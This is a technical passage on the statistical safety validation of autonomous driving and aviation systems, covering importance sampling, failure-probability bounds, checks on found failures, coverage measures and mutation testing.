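A fixed shift of 1.5 ignores what has happened so far in a run. If the drift has reached 9 after five steps, a typical failure needs only about 1.3 per step from there. If it has reached 5, a typical failure needs about 2.1. The ideal proposal for a single step, in a form given by Corso and colleagues, takes this into account:

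$$q(x \mid s) = p(x \mid s)\,\frac{P_{\text{fail}}(s')}{P_{\text{fail}}(s)}.$$

Here $P_{\text{fail}}(s)$ is the probability of failing from state $s$, and $s'$ is the state that disturbance $x$ leads to. The proposal weights each disturbance in proportion to how much it raises the probability of failure.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) approximates this with a neural network that maps the state to the mean and covariance of a normal distribution. The weight of a run is the product of the density ratios at each step, $p(x_t \mid s_t)/q(x_t \mid s_t)$, because all the simulator's other terms cancel.

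Training keeps a set of trajectories that gradually come to resemble failures. In each round, the network proposes new trajectories. Each one replaces an old trajectory with probability $\min(1, w'/w)$, where $w'$ and $w$ are the new and old weights, and the network then learns to make the kept trajectories more likely. During training, a smooth curve replaces the sharp boundary between failing and not failing so that near misses get some credit, but the final estimate uses the sharp boundary.

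The method was tested on a pendulum that can fall either way, a crosswalk, an aircraft encounter and the F-16's ground collision avoidance system. Each method had 50,000 runs per trial. The table gives the average size of the error over ten trials.

| | Pendulum | Crosswalk | Aircraft | F-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Disturbances per run | 20 | 500 | 40 | 1,200 |
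| Plain Monte Carlo | 81% | 28% | 54% | 74% |
| Cross-entropy, ignoring the state | 53% | 22% | 26% | 113% |
| Earlier reinforcement learning method | 47% | 41% | 91% | 94% |
| State-dependent proposal | 6% | 9% | 18% | 9% |

The pendulum experiment is a real example of two-sided drift. The cross-entropy method pushed the pendulum in only one direction, and its estimates were 54% too low on average. The spread between trials was only 5 percentage points, so repeating the analysis would not have revealed the error. The state-dependent proposal learned to push the pendulum in whichever direction it was already leaning, so one normal distribution per state covered both sides.

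The improvement is large, but the smallest errors in the table are uncertain. The reference probabilities come from 10 million random runs, which contain only about 200 pendulum failures, so the pendulum probability is uncertain by about 7%. On the aircraft problem, the gain over cross-entropy is less than the factor of two that Delecki and colleagues claim in their conclusion.

The network takes the full state as input, from 2 numbers for the pendulum to 13 for the F-16, so it can't be used unchanged when part of the state is hidden. A tester can instead give it the history of disturbances and visible outputs, as the recurrent stress-testing network does. The weights remain correct because computing them requires only the density from which the test drew each disturbance, regardless of the network's inputs. But the network then has to infer the hidden state from the history, so it has to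 learn more from the same runs.

In *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, Corso (2021) found that state-dependent sampling was more efficient than ordinary importance sampling but was limited by the size of the state space. When there are several other road users, Corso solves the problem for each one separately and then combines the results.

### Low-rank mixtures for many disturbances

A proposal for the whole run avoids the need for any state, but it has to describe how hundreds of disturbances vary together. A full covariance matrix for 202 disturbances has 20,503 distinct entries, far too many to fit reliably from a few thousand weighted runs. Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, restrict each covariance matrix to the form

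$$C = \sigma^2 I + W W^\top,$$

where $W$ has only eight columns. The disturbances then have equal, independent noise plus extra variation along eight learned directions, which takes 1,616 numbers instead of 20,503. A mixture of eight such distributions can cover several kinds of failure.

They fitted these mixtures with the cross-entropy method and compared them with full-covariance mixtures over 50 trials. The "branches" problem is a test function with four failure regions, and the oscillator is a vibrating mass that can move too far in either direction. The last column shows the error plain Monte Carlo would have with the same number of runs as the low-rank method.

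| Problem | Disturbances | Low-rank error | Full-covariance error | Plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branches | 40 | −2% ± 2% | −99.7% | ± 19% |
| Branches | 60 | 0% ± 3% | −99.9% | ± 19% |
| Oscillator | 100 | −1% ± 2% | −99.9% | ± 19% |
| Oscillator | 200 | 0% ± 3% | −99.9% | ± 19% |
| F-16 | 202 | −49% ± 62% | −99.9% | ± 15% |

The full-covariance mixtures missed almost all the failure probability, even though their samples had a coverage of 0.945 on the larger oscillator, close to the low-rank mixture's 0.953. Good coverage of the failures therefore doesn't guarantee usable weights.

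On the first four problems, the low-rank mixture reduced the error to between a sixth and a tenth of plain Monte Carlo's. On the F-16 problem, its average estimate was about half the true value, and plain Monte Carlo with the same 69,000 runs would have been much better. All five problems have failure probabilities between 0.06% and 0.1%, which plain Monte Carlo can still measure. Kruse and colleagues didn't test the much rarer failures for which importance sampling matters most.

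### What can be guaranteed

The errors above are estimates, and a regulator may want a bound that holds with a stated confidence. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one for a defensive mixture that draws a share $\alpha$ of its runs from a learned failure region and the rest from the original distribution. No weight can then exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. With probability at least $1-\beta$,

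$$P_{\text{fail}} \le \hat{P} + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{V}\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)(1-\alpha)},$$

where $\hat{V}$ is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. The theorem as printed puts the last term under the square root, but the proof ends with the version given here.

The bound makes no assumption about the shape of the failure region, but it requires independent runs and densities that the tester can compute for both distributions. The tester must also fix the proposal before drawing the runs used in the bound. Dietrich and colleagues vary only the starting conditions (twelve for their simulated quadrotor), not a disturbance at every step.

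With a million runs and $\beta = 10^{-6}$, the new bound on the quadrotor's failure probability was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for the standard binomial bound from plain simulation. The true probability was about 0.0137. On a braking problem with a failure probability of 0.00845, the new bound also approached the true value faster.

Neither of these failures is rare, and the advantage disappears for rare failures. With the quadrotor's settings, the last term alone is about $40/N$, so a million runs can't give a bound below $4 \times 10^{-5}$, however good the proposal is. Plain simulation with no observed failures would give a bound of about $14/N$ at the same confidence.

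A better inequality could lower the 40, but a guarantee would still have to allow for a failure region that the learned proposal missed entirely. Only the runs from the original distribution can find such a region. If it has probability $u$, ruling it out takes about $\ln(1/\beta)/((1-\alpha)u)$ runs, slightly more than with plain Monte Carlo. Importance sampling can measure known kinds of failure with hundreds of runs instead of millions, but without further assumptions about the system, it can't reduce the number of runs needed to rule out unknown kinds.

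## Judging a found failure and an empty search

An estimate of the failure probability counts every failing run, including those caused by a simulator glitch, an implausible disturbance or a situation that no system could have survived. Five checks identify these cases. Replaying the failure comes first because the later checks rerun it. Removing unneeded disturbances comes before judging plausibility because those disturbances make a failure look less likely than it is.

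### Replaying the failure

One replay is enough to check a found failure if the simulator is fully repeatable. Otherwise, the tester needs several replays, and the run that the search reported shouldn't count as one of them, because the search selected it for failing.

If the failure recurs with probability $r$ per replay, it recurs in all of $n$ replays with probability $r^n$. A tester who sees it recur in all $n$ can say with 95% confidence that $r$ is at least $0.05^{1/n}$. This lower bound is about 55% after five replays and about 90% after thirty.

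Replays of the same test can also end in different failures. Valle and colleagues, who tested lifts and a small wheeled robot, therefore grouped the failures from repeated runs and pursued the largest group. The grouping method needs to be chosen carefully, because on the robot, k-means clustering found three kinds of failure in data that varied by about 5 centimetres, while a method that allows for overlapping groups found one.

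### Removing what the failure doesn't need

Valle and colleagues shorten failing tests with *delta debugging*. In one of their examples, the robot leaves its track at the 17th of 20 waypoints. The method drops the waypoints after the failure, then starts the run from waypoint 9, then from waypoint 13. If a later start no longer produces the failure, the method moves the start back to an earlier waypoint.

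The basic version runs each shortened test 30 times. It accepts the cut if the failure rate hasn't clearly dropped and a statistical test finds no significant difference between the old and new failures. The second condition is weak, since a test on a few dozen runs can easily miss a real difference. Still, the shortened tests were reliable. Three of the six lift tests reproduced the failure in every run. On the robot, tests shortened by the faster version had a median reproduction rate of 100% on two circuits and above 80% on the third.

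A tester can't start a run halfway through when the simulator's state is hidden, because that requires setting the state. The tester can instead keep the full run and set disturbances to their most likely value, one group at a time, for as long as the run still fails. In the ten-step drift example, a failure might consist of ten disturbances of 2. The tester can set two of them to 0, which leaves a sum of 16, but setting a third to 0 would stop the run from failing. The simplified failure has about 55 times ($e^4$) the probability density of the original. It still isn't the most likely failure, because the tester hasn't rebalanced the remaining disturbances.

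As a partial solution, a tester who controls the seeds can try several replacement seeds at a step and, among those that still lead to the failure, keep the one with the highest likelihood.

### Checking that it is plausible

The cleaned-up failure can now be compared with ordinary operation. A simple method is to draw a few hundred random runs, cut them off at the step where the failure occurred, and see where the failure's log-likelihood falls among theirs. For the drift, the comparison can be calculated exactly. About one random run in 59,000 has disturbances at least as large overall as ten 2s, and about one in 2,500 has disturbances at least as large overall as the shortened version's. In the truck study by Warner and colleagues, removing the pointless push to the right would probably also have made the search's failures look more plausible.

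This comparison is only as good as the disturbance model, so someone who knows the real system also has to examine the failure. In the industry review by Song and colleagues, practitioners doubted a method that alters individual pixels, because it was unclear whether a real camera would record such images. They also questioned methods that reward any violation of a requirement, such as speeding, without constraints to keep the traffic realistic.

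### Could any system have avoided it?

Warner and colleagues examined whether the nine collisions from their diffusion sampler could have been avoided. They called a collision unavoidable if preventing it would have required braking harder than 7 m/s², the truck's limit. They classified four collisions as unavoidable by this rule and attributed the other five to the planner.

The split depends on when the tester measures the required braking. For closing speed $v$ and gap $g$, the required braking is $v^2/(2g)$, which grows without limit as the gap closes. At 10.7 metres per second, a typical impact speed in these collisions, it passes 7 m/s² about 0.8 seconds before impact, whatever the truck did earlier. In the truck study, the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, while the first warning sign (a time to collision below 1.5 seconds) came 2.24 seconds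 before impact. Unless the other vehicle entered the truck's path at the last moment, earlier braking might have prevented some of the four "unavoidable" collisions.

A better test applies a reference manoeuvre from the moment the danger appears. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark that inserts objects into the path of driving models, checks whether braking at any constant rate up to 8 m/s² from the initial speed would have prevented the collision, so the result doesn't depend on the model under test. With half a second of warning, the collision was unavoidable in 22% of the samples in one dataset and 28% in the other, but it was avoidable in every sample at longer warning times.

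*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses a looser rule for collisions that a pair of language models generates in CARLA. A collision is avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the car had either 5 metres of free space to the side or enough room ahead to stop. By this rule, 40% of the collisions were avoidable under one speed policy for the tested car and 80% under another. The test road had four to six lanes, where free space to the side is common, and the paper describes the result as weak evidence of a correctable fault.

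| Rule | Braking limit | Distance needed to stop from 11.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Ghazal and colleagues | 6.5 m/s² | 11.1 m, including a 1.5 m margin |
| Warner and colleagues | 7 m/s² | 9.0 m |
| *ReactBench-AD* | 8 m/s² | 7.8 m |

If a pedestrian steps out 8.5 metres ahead of the crosswalk car, the collision is therefore avoidable under only one of the three braking limits. None of these distances includes a reaction time.

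Another criterion is based on sensor detections. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) counts a collision as avoidable if both the camera and the lidar detected the other road user in at least 90% of the last 60 frames, which is 2.7 of the last 3 seconds. This rule can excuse collisions caused by the system's own poor detection. Braking rules instead use true positions, so they can count a collision as avoidable even when no software receiving the same faulty measurements could have avoided it. Fixing that failure requires a better sensor, and a tester who blames the planner will have engineers working on the wrong component.

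Some generators don't check whether a collision was avoidable. *CCFM* (2026), which produces collisions of a requested type, acknowledges that its evaluation doesn't separate avoidable collisions from physically unavoidable ones. CCTest instead uses braking distance and acceleration to compute the hardest situations a car could still handle. Practitioners in the review by Song and colleagues considered it highly valuable, because differences between systems show most clearly near that limit.

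### Trying a second simulator

A failure that appears in only one simulator may be caused by a fault in that simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, measured how often this happens. They tested three neural networks that keep a car in its lane, using the simulators BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. Each test was a road with several bends, and the car failed if it strayed more than 2.2 metres from the centre of its lane.

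MultiSim runs every road in two simulators during the search and favours roads on which both report similar deviations. A sample of the failures was then rerun five times in a third simulator, and a failure counted as valid only if it recurred all five times. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for an earlier method that searches in each simulator separately and then exchanges the results, and 47% for searches in a single simulator.

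Part of MultiSim's advantage is built in, because its failures have already occurred in two simulators before validation starts. The number of valid failures is a fairer comparison, and MultiSim's gain on that measure is less consistent. For the oldest of the three networks, a search in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair of simulators.

No pair of simulators was best for every system, so a tester can't use a pair's results on one system to predict its results on another. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures were valid for one network and 98% for another, but only 25% for the third. The best pair for the third network was BeamNG and Udacity, with 80% valid.

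A failure that appears in two simulators might still not happen on a road, since both may leave out the same thing. If the second simulator doesn't reproduce the failure, the failure could still be real, because a cruder simulator may be unable to produce it. The fast simulators in SimFusion, for example, missed most of the failures that the slow ones found. Engineers should put a failure that doesn't transfer at the bottom of their list and note which simulator produced it.

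### When random runs find nothing

Suppose $N$ independent runs, drawn from the disturbance model, produce no failure. If the failure probability were $p_0$ or more, the chance of this would be at most

$$(1-p_0)^N \le e^{-Np_0}.$$

To rule out $p_0$ with 95% confidence, the tester needs this chance to be at most 5%, which gives

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_0)} \approx \frac{3}{p_0}.$$

For a failure rate of one in a thousand, that is 2,995 runs. The 2,000 random runs of the commercial truck software produced no collision, so they support a rate below about one in 670 cut-ins under that noise model. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every failure probability as equally plausible requires one run fewer.

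The standard survey of safety validation gives a different formula for the same situation, based on *Hoeffding's inequality*. For $N$ independent values between 0 and 1, the inequality limits how far their average can fall below the true mean $\mu$. Its derivation uses the fact that any such value $X$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}[e^{s(\mu - X)}] \le e^{s^2/8}$ for every $s > 0$. Multiplying over $N$ values and applying Markov's inequality, the chance that the average falls short by $t$ or more is at most

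$$e^{N(s^2/8 - st)},$$

which is smallest at $s = 4t$, where it equals $e^{-2Nt^2}$. Allowing for errors in both directions doubles it. If no run fails and the true rate is at least $p_0$, the average has fallen short by at least $p_0$, so the tester needs

$$2e^{-2Np_0^2} \le 0.05, \qquad N \ge \frac{\ln 40}{2p_0^2}.$$

For a failure probability of one in a thousand, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.84 million runs, over 600 times as many as the direct calculation. Both formulas are correct, but Hoeffding's requires more runs because it holds for any variable between 0 and 1. That includes a fair coin flip, which has a variance of 1/4, while a failure that happens once in a thousand runs has a variance of about 0.001. The gap grows as failures become rarer. For one in a million, the direct calculation requires 3 million runs and Hoeffding's inequality requires 1.8 trillion.

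The tester should fix the number of runs in advance and restart the count from zero after changing the system, because runs of the old version cannot establish anything about the new one with certainty.

### Why a search can't borrow these bounds

Both calculations multiply probabilities across runs, which is valid only if the runs are independent and come from the disturbance model. An adaptive search breaks both conditions because it uses earlier results to choose later runs and draws them from its own distribution. For example, a search that shrinks its disturbances when it has no miss distance could make a million runs on the drift with almost no chance of a failure. The resulting bound, 3 divided by a million, would be misleadingly low.

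An empty search is evidence against the kinds of failure it would probably have found. The greedy search over ten seeds per step finds the drift's failure in 58% of attempts. On another system, four independent attempts would all miss a fault that is equally easy for that search to find with probability $0.42^4$, or about 3%. This argument is sound, but it depends on the search's success rate, which nobody knows in advance for a real system.

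A tester who wants a bound as well can set aside part of the budget for plain random runs and apply the 3-over-$N$ rule to those alone.

### Measuring what the tests covered

Coverage measures describe how thoroughly the tests have filled the space of possible runs, and they need no failures.

*Dispersion* is the radius of the largest empty ball, meaning the greatest distance from any possible trajectory to the nearest tested one:

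$$\max_{x}\,\min_{i}\; d(x, x_i).$$

The tester needs a distance $d$ between trajectories and bounds on the space, but normally distributed disturbances are unbounded. Even with bounds, the number of runs needed grows rapidly with the number of disturbances. If each of the drift's ten disturbances stays between −3 and 3, it takes at least 24 million runs to leave no ball of radius 1 empty. For the crosswalk's 600 disturbances, it takes more than $10^{900}$. A less strict measure averages the distance from each point of a grid to the nearest test, but a grid in 600 dimensions is just as infeasible.

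*Star discrepancy* measures how evenly the tests are spread. For each box $B$ that starts at one fixed corner of the space, it compares the share of the tests inside $B$ with $B$'s share of the total volume. The score is the largest difference. Allowing arbitrary regions would always give the worst possible score, because a region could consist of tiny patches around the tested points. The tester again needs limits and a volume.

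Star discrepancy also treats equal volumes as equally important. Rescaling each disturbance so that equal volumes have equal probability fixes this, but missing a region that holds a millionth of the probability then changes the score by at most a millionth. A set of tests could therefore score almost perfectly on the drift without containing any failures.

Testers can apply the same measures to the states a system reaches instead of to its disturbances, which usually means fewer dimensions. But many combinations of position and speed are unreachable, so coverage may level off far below 100%, and a tester waiting for full coverage would never stop. Testers can instead track the *growth rate*, which is the increase in coverage divided by the number of tests added, and stop when it becomes small. However, the growth rate also becomes small when a search gets stuck repeating the same kind of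 run.

Hidden state makes coverage less informative. State coverage misses differences in the tracker's memory, where the fault may lie. A search that controls disturbances only through random seeds can't compute disturbance coverage, because it doesn't have the disturbance values.

A practical compromise is to measure coverage over a few features that engineers choose. Sorokin and colleagues mapped their roads by number of bends and sharpest curvature. In one example, 412 tests filled 48 cells of the map, 13 of which contained a failure. The map is easy to read, but it can't show a failure that depends on something else, such as the order of the bends.

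Finding many failures does not imply good coverage. In the SimFusion experiments, Sorokin and colleagues grouped the failures from all their methods into clusters. In the pedestrian scenario, a search that used a statistical model to skip some simulations found 164 failures per run, compared with 76 for a search using only the slow simulator, but it covered 11% of the clusters, compared with 60%. This measure of coverage leaves out any cluster of failures that none of the methods found.

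### Planting a known fault

The argument about empty searches still needs the probability that the search finds a fault when there is one. A tester can measure this probability by deliberately adding a fault and running the search.

In *mutation testing*, software engineers make small deliberate errors in a program and check whether its tests detect them. Shin (2026), in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, proposes using it to decide when driving tests can stop. Shin argues that existing scenario coverage treats the driving system as a black box and so can't confirm that the tests have exercised its internal safety mechanisms. The proposed method plants faults in the messages between modules, for example by deleting an obstacle from the perception module's output between the second and third seconds of a run. The tests catch a fault weakly if it changes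 the steering or throttle but causes no accident, and strongly if it leads to a safety violation that the original system avoided.

Some planted faults never change the control signals in any test. Shin would treat these as harmless by design, but the tests may be too weak to reveal them. Random differences between replays can also look like the effect of a fault.

A black-box tester usually can't reach the messages between modules, but can plant faults by wrapping the whole system and altering its inputs and outputs. The wrapper might hide a pedestrian for half a second when several sensor errors line up, or delay the brakes after an unusual sequence of movements. By making the trigger progressively rarer, the tester can see when the search stops finding the fault. The tester shouldn't tune the search on these faults and then measure it on the same ones.

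Published experiments of this kind seem to be scarce. Shin's paper is a proposal without experiments and notes that nobody has yet shown for driving systems that tests which catch simple planted faults also catch complex real ones. The closest evidence comes from faults that engineers already knew about. The crosswalk searches found that the driving software failed to detect people on the kerb, and the search on ACAS X found the conflicting messages among three aircraft. These successes are encouraging but don't give a detection rate.

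### What no choice of inputs can reveal

A search can't find a failure caused by fog if the simulator has no fog. A tester can add fog, but only if someone thinks of it, so the list of disturbances deserves as much review as the results.

The search also can't find faults inside components that the simulation holds fixed or replaces. When a simulator passes the software a noisy position instead of a camera image, the real vision system never runs, so its mistakes can't occur. A memory leak that stops the computer after ten hours won't appear in 50-second runs.

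Finally, the simulator may behave differently from the world. Even differences between simulators can matter a lot. In the lane-keeping study, one of the three networks, which others had trained in CARLA, failed consistently in the three test simulators until Sorokin and colleagues retrained it on data from those simulators. Warner and colleagues do not examine how simulation differs from reality for the truck.

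These gaps limit any bound from simulation. Suppose the tests support a failure rate below $p$, but a share $u$ of real encounters contains something the simulator can't produce. Without other evidence about those encounters, the real failure rate could be as high as

$$(1-u)\,p + u.$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand and $u$ is one in a hundred, the limit is about 1.1%. More simulation cannot bring it below 1%, which requires a better simulator or data from real operation.

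### What practitioners said

The industry review by Song and colleagues suggests that people who test cars worry more about these questions than about finding failures. Practitioners at the car maker proposed twelve open questions, and five of the practitioners rated each question from 1 to 5. Two questions tied at 4.40: how a system's architecture should affect its testing, and how to argue that testing is complete for driving systems that consist of one end-to-end neural network. Next, at 4.20, was how to show that a simulator is credible and manage its gap from reality. The exact order means little, because with five raters a difference of 0.20 is one point from one person.

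The reviewed research had different priorities, with 16 of the 17 papers that matched the top two questions generating dangerous scenarios and only one addressing completeness. Practitioners found most of the 16 relevant and said they already used techniques similar to subset simulation. But they doubted that such methods can handle the number of dimensions in a real scenario. Their infrastructure also couldn't yet run or modify simulations freely on a large scale, because many of their scenarios are recordings.

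The review leaves open four questions about completeness: what coverage to aim for, how much is achievable, how to measure it, and how it relates to safety.
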